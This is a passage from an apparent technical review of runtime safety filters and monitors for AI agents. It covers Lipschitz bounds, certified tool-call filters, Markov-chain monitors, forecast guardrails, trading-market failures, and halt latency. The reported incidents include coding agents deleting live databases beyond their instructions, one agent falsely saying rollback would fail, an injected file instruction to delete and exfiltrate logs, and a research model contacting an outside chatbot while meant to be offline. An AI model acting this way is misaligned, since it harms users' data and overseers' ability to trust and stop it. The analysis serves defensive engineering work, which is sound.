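Self-attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, so the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as locally but not globally Lipschitz. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the need for bounded inputs hardly matters in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. But every function on a finite set of points has a Lipschitz constant, even if its values change enormously between neighbouring points, and a filter needs a constant small enough to leave a usable margin.

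In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) calculated how large the constant for one attention layer can be. Networks normalise their vectors before each attention layer, so that none is longer than some R. For n tokens, the constant then grows no faster than √n, multiplied by a factor that depends on R and the network's weights. In BERT, an early language model, the measured constant grew at about n^(1/4) on ordinary text and at √n on inputs built to be difficult. The measured texts had at most 100 tokens, while an agent may work with 100,000. If the same rates held over that range, the constant would grow about 6-fold on ordinary text and 32-fold on the difficult inputs. An attacker who controls a web page the agent reads might be able to push the constant's growth towards the higher rate.

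Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a full model's many layers quickly gives enormous numbers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 for the whole network. It predicted 21 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary network. Matching the ordinary network's accuracy raised the bound to 10^264.

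The true constant may be far smaller. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with the 10^264 bound was 160, so the network was operating far from the worst case. But a proof can use only a proven bound, and a margin based on 10^264 would be even less usable than the unicycle's margin of 10^50.

### Small changes that select a different tool

Even a perfectly smooth network produces discrete tokens. Suppose a model gives the tool name "archive" a score of 5.01 and "delete" a score of 5.00. If the model always picks the highest score, raising the score for "delete" by 0.02 reverses the choice. Choosing at random, using probabilities computed from the scores, makes those probabilities change smoothly, but each call still goes to one tool or the other.

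In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which tool a model called by altering its hidden state. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the model's hidden states over a few requests that needed it. They then added part of the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state for a new request. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this produced the intended tool name for 56 to 78 per cent of 210 pairs of tools. Random changes of the same size worked for at most three pairs. As the added vector grew, the hidden state's similarity to each tool's average changed smoothly, but the call switched at a single point.

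The experiment added deliberate and often large vectors, so it doesn't show that a tiny change can redirect any call. A tiny change is enough only near the switching point, so the distance to that point could serve as a margin. Wu and colleagues found that calls were more often wrong when the hidden state was about equally similar to two tools. In three models, this signal ranked a wrong call as riskier than a correct one 74 to 79 per cent of the time, which makes it useful as a warning but not reliable enough to guarantee that a call is correct.

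An average over many requests can hide these switches. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), strengthening a similar vector raised the share of requests on which five models called a tool from near zero to near one, but on any single request a model either calls a tool or doesn't. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) points out that such studies test only yes-or-no choices or swaps between two tools, so they don't show how steering affects a long task with many possible actions.

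Even after the model has chosen a tool, a small change in the tool's arguments can greatly change the consequences. "Delete project/temp" and "delete project" differ by one word, but the second command deletes the whole project. A continuous representation ensures only that similar inputs produce similar hidden states. Those states can still lead to very different outcomes, for example when two tools are tied and a slight change determines which one the model chooses.

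The theorems of Tran and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues cover only the model's internal representation. Tran and colleagues state that the classifiers can label a hidden state safe while later layers still produce unsafe text. The margin in *From Refusal to Recovery* does measure consequences. Its exact value function would not require those consequences to be continuous, but no proof covers the learned version.

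A filter can avoid the switching point by waiting until the model has written the whole tool call, then checking the call before it runs. The filter no longer needs a bound on how hidden states move, but it needs a correct prediction of what the call will do.

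## Software agents: filters built on discrete states, and tests of their predictions

A filter can predict what a tool call will do by looking up what the same kind of call did before, since agents routinely log each call and its result. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents…*, use such logs to build a filter with a proven limit on the probability of irreversible harm. The proof doesn't use slopes or distances between states.

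### Yes-or-no facts as the state

An agent's history is every prompt, tool call and reply so far. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of *predicates*, statements that are either true or false, such as "the agent has permission to write" or "the agent is in a protected folder". Five predicates give at most 2⁵ = 32 states. The actions are a fixed list of tool-call types. If a tool's arguments matter, the engineer can split its calls into several types, such as "delete in production" and "delete elsewhere". One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

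For each pair of a state and an action, the engineer lists every state that could come next. The theorem then needs four more assumptions:

- The predicates capture all relevant history. Given the current state and action, nothing earlier in the transcript changes the probabilities of the next state. This is the *Markov property*.
- Harm is permanent, so a system that enters an unsafe state stays there.
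- Halting is always possible and always safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.

Since harm is permanent, the filter only has to limit the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of calls, T. HALT is the fallback policy. Unlike the car's brakes, it needs no stopping distance, but the assumption that it is safe can still fail. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

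### Confidence sets from logs

For each pair, the filter estimates the probabilities of the next states from the recorded frequencies. It then allows for every distribution within a distance β of the estimate, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The radius is

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2)R/δ ) ),

where n is the number of samples for the pair, k is the number of listed outcomes, and R is the number of pairs with more than one listed outcome. The number δ is the permitted probability that any of the R sets misses the true distribution.

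With two outcomes, 96 pairs and δ = 0.05, (2² − 2) × 96/0.05 = 3,840, whose logarithm is about 8.25. With 4,000 samples, β is √(2 × 8.25/4,000) ≈ 0.064, and with 100 samples it is about 0.41. Raising one probability means lowering others by the same total, so the true probability of an outcome can exceed its recorded frequency by at most β/2, which is 3.2 percentage points with 4,000 samples and about 20 with 100.

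The engineer has to choose n before looking at the logs, because an agent's earlier results influence how often it repeats a call. Suppose each read of a file has a 0.5 chance of producing a confirmation, and the agent keeps reading until it gets one. The share of successful reads in such an episode averages ln 2 ≈ 0.69 rather than 0.5, because the agent always stops on a success. The filter therefore uses only the first n results for each pair. If a pair has fewer than n, the filter ignores them all and allows for every distribution over the listed outcomes.

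### The worst case over agents and probabilities

Let B_k(s) be an upper bound on the probability of harm within the next k calls from state s. It is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 after HALT, and B₀ is 0 in every other state. The filter computes the rest step by step:

B_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over distributions q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) B_{k−1}(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set for the pair and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum over actions stands for the most harmful agent the filter would allow. The maximum over distributions stands for the least favourable environment that the logs leave open.

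By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, B_T at the starting state is an upper bound on the probability that any agent behind the filter causes harm within T calls. The proof is by induction on k. If B_{k−1} is no lower than the true worst case at every possible next state, and the true distribution is in the confidence set, then the maximum is no lower than the true worst case either. The bound covers every agent, so a company can replace the language model without recomputing it, as long as the tools, permissions and predicates stay the same.

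The bound can be very cautious. If a call did no harm in 4,000 trials, but harm is one of its two listed outcomes, B₁ is 0.032. If the agent may make the call ten times, the bound rises to 1 − 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.28, and bringing it below 0.05 would take about 158,000 harmless trials. Part of this caution comes from the formula, which does not tighten the bound when the recorded frequency is exactly zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses exact binomial intervals for a similar filter. For 4,000 independent trials, such an interval would limit the risk of a single call to about 0.002.

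Baheri and Wei's algorithm begins by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until B_T at the start is within a chosen budget. It favours removals that reduce the risk a lot with little disruption to the task. A filter that permits only HALT always meets the budget, so the search always finds a filter, though it may return one that stops the agent from doing anything.

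### Actions missing from the logs

If the agent that produced the logs never deleted anything in production, the confidence set for a deletion there contains every distribution over its listed outcomes, including one in which harm is certain. The worst-case probability of harm is then 1, so the filter has to forbid the deletion wherever the agent could easily attempt it. The filter can permit a call without any data if all of the call's listed outcomes are harmless. The logs therefore have to cover normal operation but need not contain accidents.

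Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system with five tools plus HALT. The agent's task was to change a production file after getting confirmation. It could do harm by giving itself write access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting a file elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs held 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did neither. The table compares five filters built from these logs, with results averaged over 200 repetitions. An adversary behind each filter tried to cause harm within ten calls.

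| Filter | Computed risk | Harm by adversary | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes recorded frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logging agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed the task 99 per cent of the time with any of the five filters in place. The first filter assigned the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified a system that an adversary could break every time. The third was safe but forbade 77 of the 96 pairs, whereas Baheri and Wei's filter forbade about four. Most unseen calls can't lead to harm once the filter has blocked the few that complete a dangerous sequence.

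A second environment, a grid with an unsafe block in the middle, had known probabilities, so Baheri and Wei could compare the bound with the true risk. From 12,000 episodes, the filter certified that the risk was at most 0.072, about eight times the true worst case of 0.009. They repeated the procedure on 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the bound every time. Because the filter discarded surplus samples, it forbade 50.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25.5 per cent if it could have used all the data.

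They then applied the file-system filter to language models without refitting it. The seven controllers were the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models, with each model run at two randomness settings. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The filter blocked forbidden calls and let the model try again, but halted it at the fourth blocked call in a row.

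Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in 0 to 84.7 per cent of episodes. With it, they caused none in 1,050 episodes, so their average rate was below 0.29 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At the lower randomness setting, the largest model obeyed 31 of the 39 hidden instructions without the filter. The filter stopped every injected deletion, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. The middle-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent, because it had been changing permissions too early and went back for confirmation once the filter blocked it. The smallest model, at the same setting, began every episode with a forbidden call and never completed the task.

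The models are small and date from 2024, but this is less of a limitation than in most tests because the adversary in the table had already looked for the worst permitted behaviour. A bigger limitation is that Baheri and Wei built both environments themselves, with a handful of tools and known outcomes, so the episodes show only that the filter works when its assumptions hold. An engineer would struggle to list the outcomes for an agent with a general command line, which could do almost anything in a single call.

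### Complete lists and sufficient predicates

A Lipschitz constant lets an engineer extend a test at one state to nearby states. Yes-or-no states have no useful measure of nearness, so the engineer has to rely on lists of each call's possible outcomes instead. Omitting a possible outcome from a list voids the guarantee, while adding an impossible one only makes the filter more cautious. An engineer could avoid omissions by listing every state as a possible outcome of every call, but every list would then include harm, and the filter would have to block any call for which it had too little data.

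Logs can't guarantee that the lists of possible outcomes are complete. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples proves an outcome impossible unless one assumes a minimum probability for every outcome that can occur. If that minimum is 1 per cent, 1,000 independent samples will miss a particular possible outcome at most about once in 23,000 cases. A bug that wipes a folder once in a million calls breaks the assumption and probably wouldn't appear in the samples.

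In the paper's simulations, which included a version of Pac-Man, filters built on single estimates often missed the required safety level when data were limited, while filters built on intervals met it. With very few samples, though, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no filter could meet the requirement.

The predicates can also fail in a subtler way, by omitting pending events. Suppose an agent schedules a script that will delete a folder in ten minutes. The scheduling call changes no file in the folder, and the folder later disappears while the agent is reading something else. Unless a predicate records the pending deletion, the filter can't distinguish this state from one with no deletion scheduled, and its listed outcomes for "read" don't include the folder disappearing.

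Baheri and Wei bound the cost of the milder form of this problem, in which history changes the probabilities but not the list of outcomes. If two histories with the same predicates give distributions that differ by at most η, the risk bound rises by at most

Tη/2.

With T = 10, an η of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.05, the entire risk budget in the file system, and an η of 0.1 gives 0.5. The penalty is zero if the filter has closed every listed route to harm, because the probabilities of harmless outcomes don't matter. The computed risk of 0 per cent in the file system suggests that this happened there. If so, the guarantee depended on the lists and hardly at all on the frequencies from the 4,000 episodes.

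They also tested the Markov property on the logs. For each pair with enough data, the test compares the next states across different previous states. If the predicates are sufficient, the previous state should make no difference. The test found no significant dependence in any of the 160 pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate that records confirmation, the test flagged four of the seven pairs it could test.

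Passing the test is weak evidence for a set of predicates, and Baheri and Wei conclude that the test can refute predicates but never certify them. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08, but randomly shuffled data produced differences of up to about 0.20, so the test could easily miss an η large enough to ruin the bound. The test also covers only one step of history, and adding the previous action to the comparison left no pair on the grid with enough data to test. An engineer who improves the predicates after a failed test needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the proof assumes that the predicates don't depend on the data.

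A good predicate doesn't help if the filter misjudges whether it holds. A program can check "the agent has write permission" exactly, but "this email contains personal data" requires a judgement, which a detector can get wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a violation when detectors sometimes fail, whatever the correlation between their failures. Correlation matters because two detectors that each miss 2 per cent of cases will both miss only 0.04 per cent if their failures are independent, but up to 2 per cent if the same documents confuse both.

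Some rules can't be enforced even with perfect predicates. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers filters that must decide before an irreversible call and must never interfere with an agent that obeys the rule. Such a filter can enforce a daily limit on transfers, because the violation happens at a definite call, but it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A payment can't be retracted once it has gone through, and blocking it would also stop an agent that was about to confirm.

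### A learned chain with a warning threshold

Baheri and Wei's filter assumes the agent will make the worst permitted choice, whereas *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) forecasts what the agent will choose. Both reduce the situation to predicates, but *ProbGuard* models the agent and its environment together as a *Markov chain*, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state. From this table, the monitor computes the probability that the system will stay safe from now on. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

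The monitor estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

(n_ij + 1)/(n_i + m_i),

where n_ij counts the recorded moves from i to j, n_i counts all recorded moves from i, and m_i is the number of moves that the engineer considers possible. Adding 1 keeps unseen moves from getting a probability of zero. After 30 observations of a state with three possible successors, one that never occurred gets 1/33, or about 3 per cent. Baheri and Wei's filter would allow for anything up to 100 per cent if it had set n above 30.

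The chain includes the agent's habits, so it can go out of date when a company changes the language model or when the monitor intervenes. Ray proves that logs from an agent without a filter may not determine how the agent will behave with one. The Qwen model, for example, changed its behavior after a refusal by going back for confirmation.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' main example also shows how easily predicates can lose relevant history. In it, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the predicates are "stove on", "robot in kitchen" and "time limit exceeded". A robot that left one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, though the second is much closer to breaking the rule. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a countdown to the state.

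They tested the monitor on seven traffic scenarios in a driving simulator, whose driver combined neural networks with hand-written rules and used no language model. Every violation had a warning before it. The length of the warning and the number of false alarms both depended on θ:

| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
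| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven scenarios had warnings of less than a second. Those warnings would come too late for the car in the earlier examples, which needs 3 s to stop from 15 m/s. A warning of 0.01 s is useless to any car here, because the monitor takes about 0.1 s to compute the probability. At θ = 0.7 the monitor also raises the alarm on every safe drive, so its warnings provide no information, however early they come.

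The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated language model:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented most of the harm, largely because it also kept the agent from completing most of its tasks. Warning the agent instead left more unsafe runs but kept four-fifths of the completed tasks. Without the monitor, the agent had 68 unsafe runs for every 100 completed tasks. The warning reduced this to 29 and the strictest stop to 25, so the two were nearly equal by this measure. The warning works only if the agent heeds it, as with the driver in the previous section who took advice from a guardrail.

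Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, too few to guarantee these results. To be 95 per cent sure that the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one, they would need 530 to 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, the formula with the added 1 would need an impractical number, because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9 per cent of steps and small errors accumulate. If a dangerous move has a probability of 0.00001 per step, the risk over 1,000 steps is about 1 per cent. Overestimating that probability by 0.0001 raises the risk to about 10 per cent. They therefore used plain frequencies for driving, which reduces the number of runs needed to between 185 and 1,016. But plain frequencies give unseen moves a probability of zero, the same choice that let the adversary through in the file system.

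*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each single estimate with an interval, and its monitor reports the highest risk given by any chain within the intervals. If the true chain is among them, the reported risk is never lower than what an ideal monitor would report from the same observations. This holds even when the monitor has only noisy sensor readings of the state. The engineer still has to know which states and moves are possible.

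### Forecasts by language models

Writing predicates takes effort for every new application. The alternative is to have a language model predict an action's consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using seven models in two environments, one with office-style digital tasks and the other with simulated household tasks. Four of the models also acted as agents, under three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no forecasts, and in the second, it could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guard obtained a forecast for each action it had to check and sent risky actions back for revision.

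The table gives a safety score out of 100 for the digital tasks and the percentage of household runs that completed the task and passed every safety check.

| Agent | Digital: none | Optional | Required | Household: none | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
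| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Requiring forecasts raised all four models' safety scores on the digital tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT, and hardly changed for the other two. On the household tasks, only Gemini did better.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT's household score fell by 5.5 points when forecasts were optional, even though GPT never requested one. Either the runs vary by that much or mentioning the forecasts in the prompt changed its behaviour. Qwen's digital score without forecasts ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger than that variation.

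With the required forecasts, an average digital task used about 850,000 tokens instead of 135,000, or 6.3 times as many, and a household task used 3.2 times as many. *DreamGuard* (2026) also identifies the overhead of a language-model forecast for every action as a weakness of such guardrails.

Optional forecasts cost less, but agents made poor use of them. On the digital tasks, agents requested at least one forecast in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They then changed their next action about nine times in ten, but at most a fifth of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found a similar problem with perfect forecasts. Their agents could try out an action in an exact copy of a game or simulated room before taking it, but most of the models did worse on average with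 this option than without it.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the forecasts separately from the agents' behaviour. Each model read the beginning of a recorded run and predicted whether the next action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Several models detected a much smaller share of violations when predicting beyond the next action, although their overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 10 actions in 100 break a rule, a model that never predicts a violation is 90 per cent accurate.

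The decline wasn't steady, and one model, Qwen-AgentWorld, still performed fairly well. The decline resembles the growth of prediction errors over a predictive filter's horizon, but part of the difficulty is different. To predict the fifth action's risk, the model must also predict the agent's four preceding actions. A filter that searches for a safe plan or assumes the worst permitted choice doesn't have to predict those actions.

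Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the forecasts that the guard used. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take such results as evidence that agents don't use the content of forecasts properly. But four of their five corruptions, including this one, left the verdict of "risky" or "not risky" intact, so the guard could still block the same kinds of action. Those tests show that the safety gain didn't depend on the explanation, though the agent apparently needed it to find a safe way to finish the task.

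The fifth corruption reversed the verdict, so the guard blocked actions the model classified as safe and passed those it classified as risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so the safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

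When the guard ran each action in a separate copy of the environment instead of forecasting the result, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, while Qwen's and GLM's stayed within a point of their earlier scores. Each trial tests only one action, so the guard can miss harm that takes several. It can also miss harm that its safety checks don't cover.

In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed it, and the run failed its safety check. The strip was still live, so a filter with "strip is live" among its predicates would have made the same decision both times.

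## Field record: fast trading software and AI agents

Exchanges had to control software that acts faster than people long before anyone ran AI agents, and regulators have investigated the worst failures in detail. Some protections check an order before it reaches the market and can reject it, as a safety filter would. Others halt trading after something has gone wrong.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

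The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began using an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this account from the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US shares and futures.

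That rule made the program sell faster as trading volume rose. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the rule required selling nearly eight times as fast, even though buyers were disappearing. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that this sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

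The price fell by 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The last 12.75 points of the fall, about 1 per cent of the price, took roughly half a second, which is too fast for anyone watching a screen to react.

At that moment, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned, so prices stabilised and rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The original seller's program kept going until 2:51 despite the pause, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

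The pause applied only to the futures. CME Group points out that futures and shares had moved almost in tandem until then, but shares kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped. This suggests that the pause helped, but CME Group was defending its own mechanism, and one event isn't enough to establish what the futures would have done without the pause.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders in the share market made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. A halt can't undo such trades, but an exchange can cancel them afterwards, and CME Group called for uniform rules on when it should.

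### Price bands and their side effects

US share markets now check prices before a trade takes place. According to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, the rule in 2020 barred any trade in a share at a price outside a band around its average over the previous five minutes. Depending on the share's price, the band extended 5, 10 or 20 per cent either side of the average, or the lesser of 15 cents and 75 per cent.

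Like the rate limit in the A330's software, the band allows gradual change but blocks abrupt change. If a price falls steadily, its five-minute average lags two and a half minutes behind, so a 5 per cent band allows a fall of about 2 per cent a minute. The E-mini fell by an average of about 0.4 per cent a minute on 6 May, so a 5 per cent band would probably not have blocked any of that fall, but it would have blocked the share trades at prices 60 per cent away.

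The band can also delay trading at a correct price. If a company announces that its main product has failed, its shares may really be worth 40 per cent less, but the band can't distinguish that fall from one caused by a faulty order. Similarly, a rate limit on a sensor can't distinguish a real gust from a false spike.

The prospect of a halt can also bring it closer, because traders who think the market is about to close have a reason to sell at once. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after its regulator concluded that they were doing more harm than good. Kirilenko and colleagues still favour short pauses, as long as the market reopens with an auction, so that traders don't race to be first when the pause ends.

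### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of an error in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to an update a few days earlier, when a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched this function on, so any order carrying the flag activated the function there. The function originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested the function, which now sent orders continuously.

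The software turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold but didn't own. The eventual loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes.

Several checks could have stopped this, but each was missing or didn't apply:

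- The router didn't compare the orders leaving it with those coming in. Even a crude comparison would have flagged millions of orders produced from 212.
- A price check kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the best market price. It didn't cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included these 212.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order.

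If the positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. The price check would have helped much less even if it had applied, because it examined one order at a time. The damage came from the total, and a single order for a few shares at the market price is harmless.

Knight had controls in its customer interface and its order management system, but the error arose after the orders had passed through them. The SEC's market access rule, adopted six months after the 2010 crash, requires checks that prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset capital limits. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks immediately before its orders reached the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under that rule (SEC, 2013).

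Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the unusual positions at the opening, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits, and lagged when volume was high.

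Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the orders continued, its engineers looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Nobody had tested this seemingly safe fallback policy under the new conditions. Disconnecting the router would have stopped further orders, though Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought.

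### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the database and its backups with a single command to Railway, which hosted them. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

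The agent gained the ability to do this when it found an access token, a string that works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full authority over the account, including the power to delete stored data. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, wrote that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token.

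Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so one command deleted both. Keeping more copies in that volume would not have helped. The newest other backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. Its employee Abdelwahab explains that a customer who deletes a project through the website must confirm the deletion, which then takes effect 48 hours later. Volume deletions on the website had the same delay. But commands sent directly by other programs ran immediately and couldn't be undone, and the agent used that route. Like Knight's controls, the safeguard worked but didn't cover the route the harmful action took.

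Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by other programs. The deletion was therefore technically reversible, but PocketOS couldn't reverse it alone, and for more than a day it didn't know whether anyone could. A filter that must decide before the command runs can't count on such a recovery.

A similar deletion at the coding company Replit in July 2025 also ended with the data recovered. The investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work. His instruction was only text in the agent's prompt, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Its error about the rollback is a reason to keep recovery procedures independent of the agent that caused the damage.

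Both reports first came from the customers who lost the data. Railway's account matches Crane's on the stored token and the immediate deletion. How often agents delete live data can't be estimated from either incident, because nobody publishes the number of agent sessions that end without damage.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

A developer can also stop the agent from outside. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The 35-second figure also appears in coverage of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

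凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains where the 35 seconds come from:

1. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions, and either raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to the central system.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

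The software stores recent permissions temporarily, so a job can keep using an old one for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay and aims to make the stop immediate. If the central system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the central system is working again. This suits research jobs, which can usually stop without harming anyone. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

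An agent that makes a tool call every three seconds makes about 11 more calls in 35 seconds. A single call can cause permanent loss if it deletes the last copy of a file. Even if someone had ordered a halt as the PocketOS deletion began, the deletion would have finished 26 seconds before the 35-second limit. Knight lost about $6 million every 35 seconds on average. Refusing further output also doesn't cancel a command that another program is already running.

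The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice the problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

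The table converts these times into calls for the same hypothetical agent, which makes one every three seconds.

| Stage | Time | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | up to 15 min | 300 |
| Acknowledgement by a person | 3 min | 60 |
| Manual stop after the automatic one failed | 2.5 h | 3,000 |
| Automatic stop within the published limit | up to 35 s | 11 |

With a working automatic stop, the total would have been at most 371 calls instead of 3,360. An instantaneous stop would have prevented only 11 more. Faster detection would help much more. So would letting the monitor stop the job without waiting for a person, but then every false alarm would interrupt a job.

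OpenAI also now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The September model was also meant to be offline, so the automatic stop covers cases where the isolation fails.

### Approval before the call

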